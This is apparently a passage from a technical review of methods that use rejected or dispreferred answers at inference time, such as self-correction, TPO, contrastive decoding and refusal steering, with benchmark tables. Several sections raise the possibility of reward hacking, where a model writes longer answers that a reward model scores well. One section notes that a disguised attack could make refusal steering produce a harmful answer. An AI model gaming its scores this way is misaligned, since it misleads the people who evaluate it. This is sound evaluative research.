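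To check whether the extra generations explain the gains from revision, Madaan and colleagues compared one Self-Refine answer with four plain samples from ChatGPT. People still preferred the refined answer to all four. That is a harder test than best-of-4 with a perfect scorer, although the Self-Refine loop can take up to nine calls to the model and the samples take four.

### Without outside feedback, models often spoil right answers

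Other early papers also reported large gains from self-correction in reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced those gains to the stopping rule. The earlier experiments had stopped revising as soon as an answer matched the known solution, so revision could never make a correct answer wrong. They ran the loop with and without this rule, for at most two rounds. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

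| Model and benchmark | First answer | Loop stops when correct | Two rounds, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test with five options per question, so we can calculate what blind guessing would achieve under the favourable stopping rule. Someone who starts with GPT-3.5's answers, learns which are wrong and guesses twice among the remaining options would fix half of them on average and end at 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so nearly all of its gain could have come from the labels showing which answers were wrong.

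Some of Self-Refine's own gains may also be due to how its prompts were worded. In the task with 30 concepts, the feedback prompt made clear that every concept had to appear, while the first prompt was less explicit. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put that requirement into the first prompt, ChatGPT scored 81.8 on its first attempt, above the 67.0 Self-Refine had reached. Revising those answers then lowered the score to 75.1.

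They also compared debate, in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers, with a majority vote over independent samples. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and majority voting scored 88.2%.

Their explanation is that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct. A request to look again is then just an extra prompt, and it may push the model off a good answer. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives an identity that makes the trade-off precise. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $R$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $H$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

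$$\Delta = (1-a)\,R - a\,H$$

Revision breaks even when $a = R/(R+H)$. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 35.0% of its wrong answers on GSM8K and spoiled 19.1% of its right ones. It gained 25.5 points because it started at only 17.4%. With the same two rates, a model that started at 65% would gain nothing and one that started at 90% would lose about 14 points. GPT-4, at 95.5%, would have to repair wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it spoils right ones just to stay level. (A start of 17.4% is far below what Llama-3.1-8B normally gets on GSM8K, so its second pass may mostly have made up for a poor first prompt.)

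So the same revision prompt can help a weak model and hurt a strong one, even if both are equally good at finding mistakes.

### Self-correction in 2025 and 2026

Revision still has mixed results in newer models. Zhang tested 29 open-weight models in 82 combinations of model and task. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, in 10 of 28 on GSM8K and in 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal inference. Some gains were large, such as Qwen3-Coder-30B's rise from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause. Zhang also compared five revision prompts on BoolQ. All of them lowered accuracy on average, the neutral one least. Prompts that pushed the model harder to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

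One remedy is to revise selectively. Zhang trained a classifier to predict, from features of the first answer such as its confidence, whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, keeping every first answer gave 80.8% accuracy, always revising gave 72.3% and using the classifier gave 86.0%. But for Qwen3-Coder on Corr2Cause, accuracy stayed at 56.1% with the classifier, so the whole gain from revising was lost. Zhang calls these results exploratory.

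Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, using tasks on which they expected a second pass to work. Their best results were on Boolean satisfiability, where the model has to find true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Averaged over five models, revision removed about two thirds of the errors, and it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 97% to 100%. Revision changed a right answer to a wrong one on at most 2.1% of these problems, compared with up to 13.25% on two benchmarks of harder reasoning and expert knowledge.

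Stav and colleagues also found that revision helped more on problem types that judge models rated easier to verify. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and did worse. The study didn't compare revision with using the same computation for fresh samples, so it is evidence that a second pass can help, but not that revision is the best use of a second call.

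*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative test of revision on open-ended work. It contains 1,000 problems in eleven fields, including law and the humanities, each with a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria. Models barely improved when asked to revise their answers over five turns without guidance. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, ending at 31.3, and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the next prompt listed the criteria that the answer had failed, most large models scored above 90, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4.

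That second result is partly to be expected, because the feedback came from the same checklist that graded the answers. Even so, the two conditions differ greatly, which is consistent with the failures that Madaan and colleagues examined in 2023. These models can usually fix a fault once someone points it out, but they are poor at finding it themselves. Smaller models had trouble with both, and Llama-3.1-8B gained only 28.7 points even with full guidance.

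Models also correct some errors before any second pass. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into models' chains of reasoning and found that open-weight models often corrected them later in the same answer. A planted error may be easier to spot than one the model made itself. But if a first answer already includes this kind of correction, a separate round of revision has fewer errors left to fix. Many rounds don't help much either. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that repeated self-correction settles at a stable level across tasks and models.

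### How TPO turns scores into a critique

If the difficulty in revising an answer is finding its fault, a reward model might help, but its score doesn't show what the fault is. Test-time preference optimization (TPO), proposed by Li and colleagues in January 2025, tries to recover that information by showing the language model a good answer beside a bad one and asking how they differ. This directly counters the argument that a rejected answer has no further use once it has been scored.

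The procedure runs as follows, with the four robotics answers as the example:

1. Sample several answers, score each with a reward model, and store the answers and scores in a cache.
2. Take the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in the cache as chosen and rejected. These are the list of five universities (−0.3) and the answer that names only MIT (−6.5).
3. Show the model the question and both answers, labelled, and ask why one was chosen and the other rejected. The critique credits the first with covering five universities and faults the second for naming one in little detail.
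4. Ask the model to turn the critique into instructions for improving the chosen answer. It suggests specifics such as programmes, professors and facilities, and adds student life, job placement rates and links with industry.
5. Sample new answers that follow the instructions, score them, and add them to the cache.
6. Go back to step 2, or stop and return the highest-scoring answer in the cache.

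Li and colleagues call the critique a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with neural network training, although the method computes no derivatives. With zero revision rounds, the procedure is the same as best-of-N.

Since the cache keeps every answer, the rejected answer is the worst so far rather than the worst of the latest batch. If every revised robotics answer scores above −6.5, which seems likely, the answer about MIT will be the rejected one in every later round. The model then compares an increasingly good answer with the same poor one, and the comparison becomes less informative. Using the second-best answer instead might reveal finer differences.

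In one of the paper's worked cases, the question is how to get water in the desert. The rejected answer is a single sentence about digging a hole or collecting morning dew, and the chosen one explains five methods. The instructions call for real examples, limitations, practical tips and references. A model could have written all of these instructions from the chosen answer alone, and the final answer doesn't mention dew.

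The other case is the question about AI tools for 2D animation. Here the rejected answer did contribute something, because the final answer includes Animaker, an online tool that the rejected answer listed and the chosen one did not. A score alone could not have supplied that name. But the case also shows how a reward model's mistake carries over into the final answer. All five descriptions in the rejected answer mention AI, as the user had asked, while four of the seven in the chosen answer mention no AI feature. The critique praised the chosen answer as more comprehensive and wrongly faulted the rejected one for giving no details about its tools. The final answer adds prices and target audiences, but four of its seven entries still have no stated connection to AI.

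### Results against DPO

Li and colleagues tested TPO on three models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Mistral-Small (22B) had already gone through preference training, while Llama-3.1-70B-SFT had not. Each run sampled five answers, then five more in each of two rounds, for a total of 15.

For comparison with training, they also trained the SFT model with DPO on pairs that the same reward model had labelled. The Arena-Hard scores below are win rates against an early version of GPT-4 on 500 difficult prompts, and the MATH-500 scores are percentages of competition problems solved.

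| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B SFT | 27.8 | 16.8 | 44.1 | 61.8 |
| 70B SFT with TPO | 33.0 | 40.5 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| 70B SFT after DPO | 32.3 | 23.1 | 50.4 | 63.4 |
| 70B Instruct | 36.9 | 34.9 | 59.0 | 66.4 |
| 70B Instruct with TPO | 39.1 | 48.5 | 69.5 | 71.6 |
| Mistral 22B | 45.7 | 38.5 | 53.8 | 57.6 |
| Mistral 22B with TPO | 53.4 | 60.5 | 72.2 | 62.2 |

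With the same reward model, the SFT model scored 50.4 on Arena-Hard after DPO and 69.7 with TPO. The gap is impressive, but some of it is probably due to longer answers. On AlpacaEval 2, TPO leads DPO by 17.4 points in raw win rate but only 0.7 in length-controlled win rate. TPO's instructions are nearly always to add material, as in the three examples above, so a judge biased toward long answers would favour it. Mistral's length-controlled gain of 7.7 points is better evidence of real improvement.

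The mathematics results are harder to dismiss, since a wrong answer doesn't score higher for being longer. TPO added 9.4 points to the SFT model and DPO added 1.6. However, the DPO model answered each question once, while TPO chose from 15 scored answers. Measuring how much the critiques contributed would require best-of-15 results for both the SFT model and the DPO model on the same problems, and the benchmark table has neither.

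Another concern is that the reward model that guided most runs also graded two of the benchmarks, HH-RLHF (general helpfulness and harmlessness) and BeaverTails (safety), so high scores there mainly confirm that TPO raises the score it optimizes. As a partial check, one run used a different reward model, from the Tulu 3 project, to guide the SFT model. The average HH-RLHF score from the usual grader still rose from −4.1 to 0.1, higher than when the grader itself guided the model (−0.6). The improvement is therefore not specific to one reward model. However, both reward models may give higher scores to long, list-heavy answers, so a rise in both would not rule out reward hacking.

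A user could supply the comparison in place of a reward model. In *Bridging Exploration and Persona* (2026), a system shows a user two responses, records which one they prefer, and adapts over ten such rounds. A rejected response then reflects that user's taste rather than a general reward model's scores. The experiments simulate the user with a judge model that is given a reference answer for that user, so real users may choose less consistently.

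### TPO without the rejected answer

Most of this evidence is about TPO as a whole. To test the effect of including the rejected response, Li and colleagues ran a revision baseline whose critique prompt shows only the best answer in the cache and asks for its strengths and weaknesses.

For the unaligned SFT model, TPO and plain revision both kept improving over five rounds, and TPO scored higher from the second round on. For the models that had already gone through preference training, TPO raised the scores further while plain revision added little. Li and colleagues show the comparison as curves of average reward-model score and don't give a number for the gap. They also don't report plain revision's benchmark results or its win rate against TPO.

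This is the most direct evidence so far that a rejected answer helps with revision, and the pattern makes sense. A critique can find the obvious faults in an unaligned model's best answer without a comparison. When an aligned model reviews its own best answer, it sees no problem, much as ChatGPT approved its own mathematics, so comparing that answer with a rejected one helps the critique begin.

The curves are a poor measure of whether seeing a rejected answer improves revision, because they track the score of the same reward model that picked the chosen and rejected answers. Showing the language model one example of each is a good way to teach it what that reward model scores highly, including any bias. TPO could outscore plain revision because it writes better answers or because it learns faster what earns a high score, and the curves would look the same. A win rate from independent judges,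 with length controlled, could separate these explanations.

TPO's critique prompt includes two answers and labels the winner. The baseline prompt leaves out both the rejected answer and the label, so either could contribute to a difference in results. Testing two answers without labels, or one answer with its label, would help to isolate the cause.

### TPO against best-of-N

Li and colleagues compared TPO's 15 answers with best-of-30 and best-of-60, using GPT-4 as the judge. TPO won 65.2% of comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5% with best-of-60. If the result holds up, a few informed revisions work better than dozens of independent tries, as one would expect if the best answers are rare under the original prompt.

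The second figure, 57.5%, is less certain than it looks. The comparison used 100 prompts drawn at random from AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and HH-RLHF. If that means 100 in total, the margin of error is almost ten points either way, so the true result could be an even split. If it means 100 from each, the margin is under six points and TPO's lead is probably real. Its lead over best-of-30 holds up in both cases.

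TPO also generates more than the fifteen samples. Each round needs one critique and one set of instructions, so two rounds bring the total to 19 generations. This is still fewer than 30, though the critique has to process two full answers as well as the question. Waiting time is a bigger difference. A best-of-60 system can generate all its answers in parallel, whereas TPO with two rounds must run seven steps in sequence: the first batch, then a critique, instructions and a new batch in each round.

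Li and colleagues found that extra rounds in TPO can make up for smaller batches. Batches of 15 with two rounds reached about the same reward-model score as batches of 10 with three rounds or batches of 5 with four. Counting the first batch, these settings generate 45, 40 and 25 answers. Using smaller batches and more rounds therefore requires fewer answers but takes longer.

TPO also needs a model that can follow its prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average score of the sampled answers fell from round to round. TPO would still return the best answer in the cache, which includes the first batch, so the reward model would score the result at least as high as best-of-N's, but the extra rounds would waste computation. Self-Refine ran into a similar limit in 2023, when the smaller model Vicuna-13B repeated its answer or made up a conversation instead of revising.

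### When training becomes cheaper

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query, where a PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, and that DPO training took 72,840. They put the cost of one query at less than 0.01% of the cost of training. It is actually 0.013%, but the more useful number is the point where the totals cross:

$$\frac{72{,}840}{9.3} \approx 7{,}800 \text{ queries}$$

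TPO saves a lot of computation for a researcher who wants to try out a new reward model on a few hundred prompts. A public service could pass 7,800 queries within minutes, and after that the DPO-trained model uses less computation in total. Counting the computation that the DPO model uses for each answer, and that needed to sample responses for its training pairs, would move this point later, but not by enough to matter to a busy service.

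By the same estimate, TPO uses about as much compute as best-of-60. A 70B model performs about 0.14 trillion operations per token, so 9.3 PFLOPs is enough to generate roughly 66,000 tokens, or 66 answers of 1,000 tokens each. The estimate assumes a maximum context of 4,096 tokens, and ordinary queries would need less, but comparing "15 samples against 60" understates how much compute TPO uses.

### Using the runners-up for their strengths

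TPO never shows the model the answers between the best and the worst, although either of the two middling robotics answers might mention a good university that the top one missed. Mo, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Self-Attention Network*, built a method around such answers. (The name refers to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens, but here the model does the weighing in prose.)

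The system samples several answers, scores them and puts the top few into a numbered list. The model analyses each answer's strengths and weaknesses, then combines the best parts into a new answer. In response to a further prompt, it criticises that answer and suggests changes to the prompts for analysis and combination. The model then writes four revised answers, the reward model scores them, and the best answers so far form the next list.

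The experiments used lists of four answers. Mo and colleagues report that they also sampled four answers at the start, so even the −6.5 robotics answer would enter the first round and drop out once better ones arrived. Here a losing answer serves as a source of material rather than an example of what to avoid. The list with Animaker served the same purpose in TPO, though by accident.

Mo and colleagues also reran TPO, so their paper is a partial replication. They used the 70B model with its weights rounded to four bits, and a newer, harder edition of Arena-Hard. The rows for TPO and the Textual Self-Attention Network (TSAN) give results for five rounds.

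| 4-bit Llama-3.1-70B | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard 2 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 22.0 |
| SFT with TPO | 18.3 | 22.2 | 6.0 | 32.0 |
| SFT with TSAN | 18.6 | 17.1 | 8.5 | 28.2 |
| SFT after DPO | 9.5 | 15.8 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

On Arena-Hard, TPO gained half a point here and finished slightly below DPO, whereas it scored 19 points above DPO in the original paper. It again beat DPO on mathematics and AlpacaEval 2, this time by a wide margin even with length controlled. TSAN did better than TPO on Arena-Hard 2 and worse on mathematics, and their length-controlled win rates were about equal. On gpt-oss 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, TSAN led on every benchmark, scoring 82.8 on Arena-Hard 2 against 75.2 for TPO and 72.5 for the model alone.

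There are two reasons to be cautious about these numbers. The SFT model solved 61.8% of MATH-500 in Li and colleagues' tests and 22.0% here, a larger drop than rounding the weights would normally cause. The average reward on HH-RLHF also fell from 2.47 to 1.96 when Mo and colleagues applied TSAN to Qwen-3-Plus, a proprietary model. A method that returns its highest-scoring candidate should not lower the average score if the same reward model both selects and grades the answers.

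TSAN uses slightly more compute than TPO, at 11.78 PFLOPs per query, so its total compute matches that of DPO training after about 6,200 queries. But it raised the reward-model score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model on which TPO had failed. Mo and colleagues suggest that a small model finds it easier to combine concrete answers than to act on an abstract critique.

If that is right, other samples can help a revision without serving as negative examples. Comparing TSAN with TPO can't establish this, because TSAN also rewrites its own prompts and adds a separate step for combining answers. A cleaner experiment would keep TPO's loop unchanged and replace the worst answer in the critique prompt with the second-best.

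## The case for steering generation away from dispreferred text

Best-of-N and revision both start from finished answers, whereas steering changes the next-token probabilities, so dispreferred text can affect an answer while the model is still writing it. This partly answers the argument that a rejected response is of no further use once it has been scored. A reward model gives a whole answer one number, but comparing two next-token distributions gives a number for every token the model could write next.

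### The general rule and its cut-off

The comparison needs a preferred source of next-token probabilities, $p^+$, and a dispreferred one, $p^-$. In the general rule, as *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, states it, each candidate token gets the score

$$\log p^+ + \alpha\,(\log p^+ - \log p^-)$$

and the software turns the scores back into probabilities that sum to 1. This amounts to multiplying $p^+$ by $(p^+/p^-)^\alpha$. The setting $\alpha$ controls the strength of the steering, and at zero the rule reduces to ordinary sampling from the preferred source. With three candidate tokens and $\alpha = 1$, it works out like this:

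| Token | $p^+$ | $p^-$ | $p^+ \times p^+/p^-$ | After normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

The first token was originally the top choice, but it is even more likely under the dispreferred source, so the rule lowers its score. The second token is three times as likely under the preferred source as under the dispreferred one, so it becomes the new top choice.

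Some methods drop the first term and rank tokens by the ratio $p^+/p^-$ alone, which can select nonsense. Suppose the example had a fourth token with a probability of 0.0001 under the preferred source and 0.000001 under the dispreferred one. Its ratio would be 100, against 3 for the second token, so these methods would rank it first even though the preferred source would almost never write it. Under the general rule, its probability is only 0.7% when $\alpha$ is 1, but 92% when $\alpha$ is 3.

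*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives a real case in which the right next word was "1961" but the token with the highest ratio was "NetMessage", whose probability was about 3 in a billion under one model and far smaller still under the other. The paper's remedy is a plausibility cut-off, which keeps a token only if its probability under the preferred source is at least a tenth of the top token's. In the four-token example above, the threshold is 0.05, so the three ordinary tokens pass and the fourth does not. The cut-off also helps when both models are confident in the right token. After "unic", "orn" has a probability near 0.99 under both models, so its ratio is close to 1 and worse tokens would outrank it if the cut-off did not exclude them.

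Contrastive decoding used a language model with 13 billion parameters as its preferred source and a model from the same family with 125 million as its dispreferred source. The small model was more prone to repetition and drifting off topic, and nobody had labelled any text as bad. Human raters judging coherence preferred the contrastive text 2.6 times as often as text from nucleus sampling, a standard method that samples from only the likelier tokens.

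A worse source of dispreferred text doesn't always improve steering. Li, Holtzman and colleagues warn that a very crude model, which only counts short word sequences, is a poor choice because it makes so many errors that its faults no longer resemble the large model's. The preferred and dispreferred sources should differ in the fault that developers want to remove and in as little else as possible. In much of the evidence on steering, a method's results depend on how well it does this.

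### Models trained on bad text

An earlier method trains the dispreferred source on text that people have labelled as bad. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 online comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic, and another on about 1.4 million comments that no annotator had. They used the pair to steer an untouched copy, whose own probability for each token is $p$:

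$$\tilde p \;\propto\; p \left(\frac{p^+}{p^-}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The experiment used $\alpha = 2$, with 25 short continuations sampled for each of 10,000 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of prompts with at least one continuation that a toxicity classifier flagged. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger language model predicts the text, and lower values usually mean more fluent text.

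| Method | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 alone | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Non-toxic model alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| GPT-2 steered away from the toxic model only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| GPT-2 steered with both models | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Most of the reduction in toxicity seems to have come from the negative examples. Training on acceptable comments barely reduced toxicity, while steering away from the toxic model removed most of it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the non-toxic model wrote the text itself instead of steering GPT-2 at the same strength. The effect was also smaller in human ratings than in the classifier's scores. In pairwise comparisons, raters judged the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic.

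The order was different for sentiment. GPT-2 continued neutral prompts with positive text 50% of the time. Steering it away from a model trained on negative film reviews raised this to 61%, but a model trained on positive reviews reached 80% on its own, and steering GPT-2 with both models gave 94%. A plausible explanation for the difference is that text can be non-toxic just by leaving out toxic content, whereas positive text needs positive content, which negative reviews don't supply.

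The perplexity figures show why the non-toxic model is useful even when the aim is only to avoid toxicity. The toxic model's text is more toxic than GPT-2's, but it also reads more like online comments, so steering away from that model alone penalises both traits. The non-toxic model also writes like an online comment, so including it cancels much of the difference in style.

This kind of steering requires little data. With about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning, it reduced toxicity to roughly the level of the best earlier method.

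This method requires access to token probabilities, which a provider can withhold. Liu, Sap and colleagues could steer a version of GPT-3 because OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for the top 100 tokens at each step, and they cut the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 51.5% to 11.1%. The sources being compared must also divide text into the same tokens. Someone who can only request finished answers from a hosted model can't use this method, but can still use best-of-N with their own reward model or ask for a revision.

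### Prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour

Training a bad model for every fault is inconvenient, and a prompt can do a similar job. Fu, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability*, run one model with two different prompts, one that encourages a quality such as harmlessness and one that discourages it. They build the prompts from scored samples:

1. Sample several responses to a query and score them with a reward model for that quality.
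2. Show the model the top half as examples to obtain better responses, and the bottom half to obtain worse ones. Keep the extremes and repeat.
3. Take the queries with the widest gap between the best and worst scores, and ask a stronger model such as GPT-4 to write one instruction that would encourage the high-scoring responses and one that would encourage the low-scoring ones.

During generation, the method ranks tokens that pass a plausibility cut-off by the ratio of their probabilities under the two prompts. To steer for several qualities at once, it adds the ratios using weights the user chooses, so the user can trade helpfulness against harmlessness without retraining. The low-scoring samples affect every later answer through a short instruction, and the system doesn't need to keep their text.

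On the HH-RLHF dataset, steering raised the reward of Llama-2-7B, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, from 0.15 to 0.50. It raised the reward of the supervised fine-tuned version from 0.40 to 0.65, but that of the version trained with reinforcement learning only from 2.73 to 2.83. On a second dataset, the reinforcement-trained version gained 0.01. Phi-2, a smaller model, still gained about 0.33 on each dataset after reinforcement learning, so prior alignment doesn't always remove the benefit of steering. The scores come from reward models, so the gains could reflect reward hacking.

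### The same refusal can be right or wrong

Whether a response is preferred depends on the prompt. A refusal is the chosen response when someone asks for help with a crime, but the rejected one when someone asks a harmless question that sounds alarming. A fixed contrast between chosen and rejected responses pushes every answer in the same direction, regardless of the prompt.

In *Please refuse to answer me!*, Qi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran each model with and without a system prompt that tells it to refuse, and used the difference between the two sets of token scores to represent refusal. Adding this difference makes refusal more likely, and subtracting it makes refusal less likely. The figures below are the refusal rates they measured, averaged over three models of 8 or 9 billion parameters.

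| Contrast | Harmless but alarming requests | Malicious requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.5% | 99.5% |
| Always add refusal | 48.0% | 99.9% |
| Always subtract refusal | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| Adaptive | 19.2% | 99.6% |

Always adding refusal hardly improves safety, which was already near its maximum, and makes the models refuse almost half of the harmless requests. Always subtracting it halves the unnecessary refusals but raises the share of malicious requests that the models fail to refuse from 0.5% to 2.5%.

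The adaptive version chooses the direction token by token. It checks whether the most likely token under the refusing prompt is also the most likely without it, with nearly as high a probability. If so, the model was going to refuse anyway, and the method strengthens the refusal. Otherwise, it subtracts the refusal scores. For a harmless question about killing in a video game, Qwen3-8B's most likely first token was "I", the start of a refusal, at 61%, while "Kill" had 0.9% and "Sure" had 0.4%. Subtracting the refusal scores raised "Kill" to 90% and "Sure" to 10%.

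In that example, a plausibility cut-off of one tenth of the top probability would have excluded both helpful tokens, however strong the steering. Qi and colleagues set the cut-off at one hundredth, which lets steering change more but gives less protection from nonsense.

The adaptive results are good, but the harmless requests come from benchmarks designed to provoke mistaken refusals, so the rates don't describe ordinary use. The switch also depends on the model's existing ability to recognize which requests it should refuse. If a disguised attack gets past the model's usual refusals, the two prompts will produce conflicting results and the method will subtract refusal, making a harmful answer more likely.

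### Human-rejected examples as the dispreferred source

Rejected responses can also go directly into the dispreferred prompt. Song, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *ICDPO* (short for in-context direct preference optimization), compare how probable a response is with and without good examples in front of it. For examples $d$, a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the score is

$$S(d, x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid [d; x])}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

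A response scores well if the good examples make it more likely. The variant that uses rejected responses puts human-chosen examples $d^+$ on top and human-rejected examples $d^-$ underneath:

$$\hat S(d^+, d^-, x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid [d^+; x])}{\pi(y \mid [d^-; x])}$$

If a response has a probability of 0.02 after the good examples and 0.01 after the rejected ones, $\hat S$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A response that is equally likely after both sets of examples scores zero, however fluent it is.

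The method applies this contrast to whole responses, so it is closer to best-of-N than to token-level steering. The model samples three responses with two good examples in its prompt, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The score comes from the examples' effect on the model, so the method doesn't require training a reward model. The table shows the average score from a separate reward model on HH-RLHF, with the good examples written by Llama-2-chat or GPT-3.5.

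| Model and source of good examples | One of the three at random | Chosen by $S$ | Chosen by $\hat S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, Llama-2-chat | 18.1 | 25.6 | 28.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-chat | 57.0 | 62.3 | 63.7 |
| Mistral-7B, Llama-2-chat | 63.7 | 68.8 | 71.2 |
| LLaMA-7B, GPT-3.5 | 10.3 | 20.3 | 24.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, GPT-3.5 | 46.4 | 53.9 | 56.8 |
| Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 61.0 |

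Adding rejected examples helped in all six cases, and in three more where the good examples came from the original dataset. The gains run from 1.4 to 7.8 points. Improving the good examples helped far more. Replacing the dataset's chosen responses with ones from Llama-2-chat raised Llama-2-7B's score under $S$ from −16.1 to 62.3. Song and colleagues also had GPT-4 rank the three candidates for 200 prompts, and $\hat S$ generally matched those rankings at least as well as $S$ did, so the improvement isn't specific to one reward model.

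In Song and colleagues' retrieval experiment, choosing examples that resemble the current prompt usually improved results, but with the original human-labelled pairs it made $\hat S$ worse on all three models. They suspect that many of the chosen responses weren't good enough, or the rejected ones bad enough, to give a clear contrast. A response labelled only as worse than another isn't necessarily bad, so these labels are a weak basis for a source meant to represent bad answers.

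### Dividing by the reference model

The two sources can also be the same model before and after preference training. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* takes a DPO-trained model and the SFT model it started from, which is its reference model. At each position, *Alignment-Aware Decoding* picks the token with the highest ratio

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

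among the tokens that pass a one-tenth cut-off under the DPO model. DPO's training objective makes this ratio an estimate of how good a response is, which is why it can serve as a guide.

The method addresses a flaw in preference-trained models, which can still give a worse response a higher probability than a better one. In theory, training multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. Suppose the reference model gives the better of two responses a twentieth of the probability of the worse one, and the better response's factor is seven times as large. After training, the better response is still only about a third as likely as the worse one. Dividing the trained model's probabilities by the reference model's leaves only the factor, which is larger for the better response.

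Here $p^-$ is just the model's old habits, and rejected responses act only through the earlier DPO training.

Berdoz and his co-authors at ETH Zurich tested the method on six preference datasets. For each, they trained the DPO model on a tenth of the training data, along with a small reward model to choose between the two samples in best-of-2. They scored the results with a stronger reward model, either trained on all the training data or taken from elsewhere. Best-of-2 is the natural baseline because generating two answers takes about as much compute as running two models for one answer. The table gives the method's win rates, in percent. Greedy decoding means always taking the DPO model's most likely token.

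| Dataset | Llama 8B, against greedy DPO | Llama 8B, against best-of-2 | Qwen 4B, against greedy DPO | Qwen 4B, against best-of-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 84 | 85 | 79 | 77 |
| Argilla | 87 | 86 | 82 | 78 |
| OpenRLHF mixture | 89 | 85 | 79 | 69 |
| HH-RLHF | 60 | 61 | 63 | 59 |
| Skywork | 78 | 76 | 74 | 76 |
| Nectar | 99 | 93 | 85 | 74 |

These margins are large, but best-of-2 is a weak baseline. It chooses between two random samples using a reward model trained on little data, and in several rows it is no harder to beat than a single greedy answer. The comparison with larger N is more impressive. On Argilla and Nectar, best-of-50 still scored lower than the steered answers, even when the same reward model both selected and graded the answers. On Skywork, best-of-4 selected this way matched the steered answers, using about twice the computation.

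Because these are reward-model scores, such a large lead could also reflect reward hacking. In the human study, which helps test this, forty raters made 502 comparisons using answers from a 3B Llama model. They preferred the steered answer 73.5% of the time over best-of-2 and 58.7% of the time over greedy DPO. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the four opponents, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the lead over best-of-2 is clear but the lead over greedy DPO is borderline. The raters ranked best-of-2 last, below greedy decoding from the model without preference training, which confirms that it was weak.

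The best evidence is probably the test on OLMo-2, two open models that another team had trained with DPO on a large mixture of preferences. With GPT-4-turbo as the judge on AlpacaEval, the steered answers beat the DPO models' greedy answers 71.5% of the time at 7B and 75.2% at 13B, and best-of-2 answers about 65% of the time at both sizes.

The choice of reference model matters a great deal. Berdoz et al. tested the matching SFT model against a smaller, general-purpose Llama model, the kind of reference used in the original form of contrastive decoding, and the version with the matching model won between 81% and 93% of comparisons. The ratio amplifies every difference between the preference-trained model and its reference. The matching SFT model differs only in lacking the preference training, whereas the smaller model also differs in size and in everything else it learned.

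Most of the main results, however, come from DPO models in which training adjusted only a small set of added weights. When training adjusted all the weights, the gains shrank, and emulated fine-tuning, a gentler form of the same contrast, beat the method in 65% to 70% of comparisons on HH-RLHF. Results on models trained by reinforcement learning were mixed. Searching harder for responses with a high ratio also made the answers worse unless the method left the model's confident choices unchanged.

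### Paying for the second pass

Using two sources requires two computations per token. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* ran at about half the speed of greedy decoding on one graphics processor, and three quarters of the speed on two. Best-of-2 uses about the same amount of computation in total but can generate its two answers in parallel.

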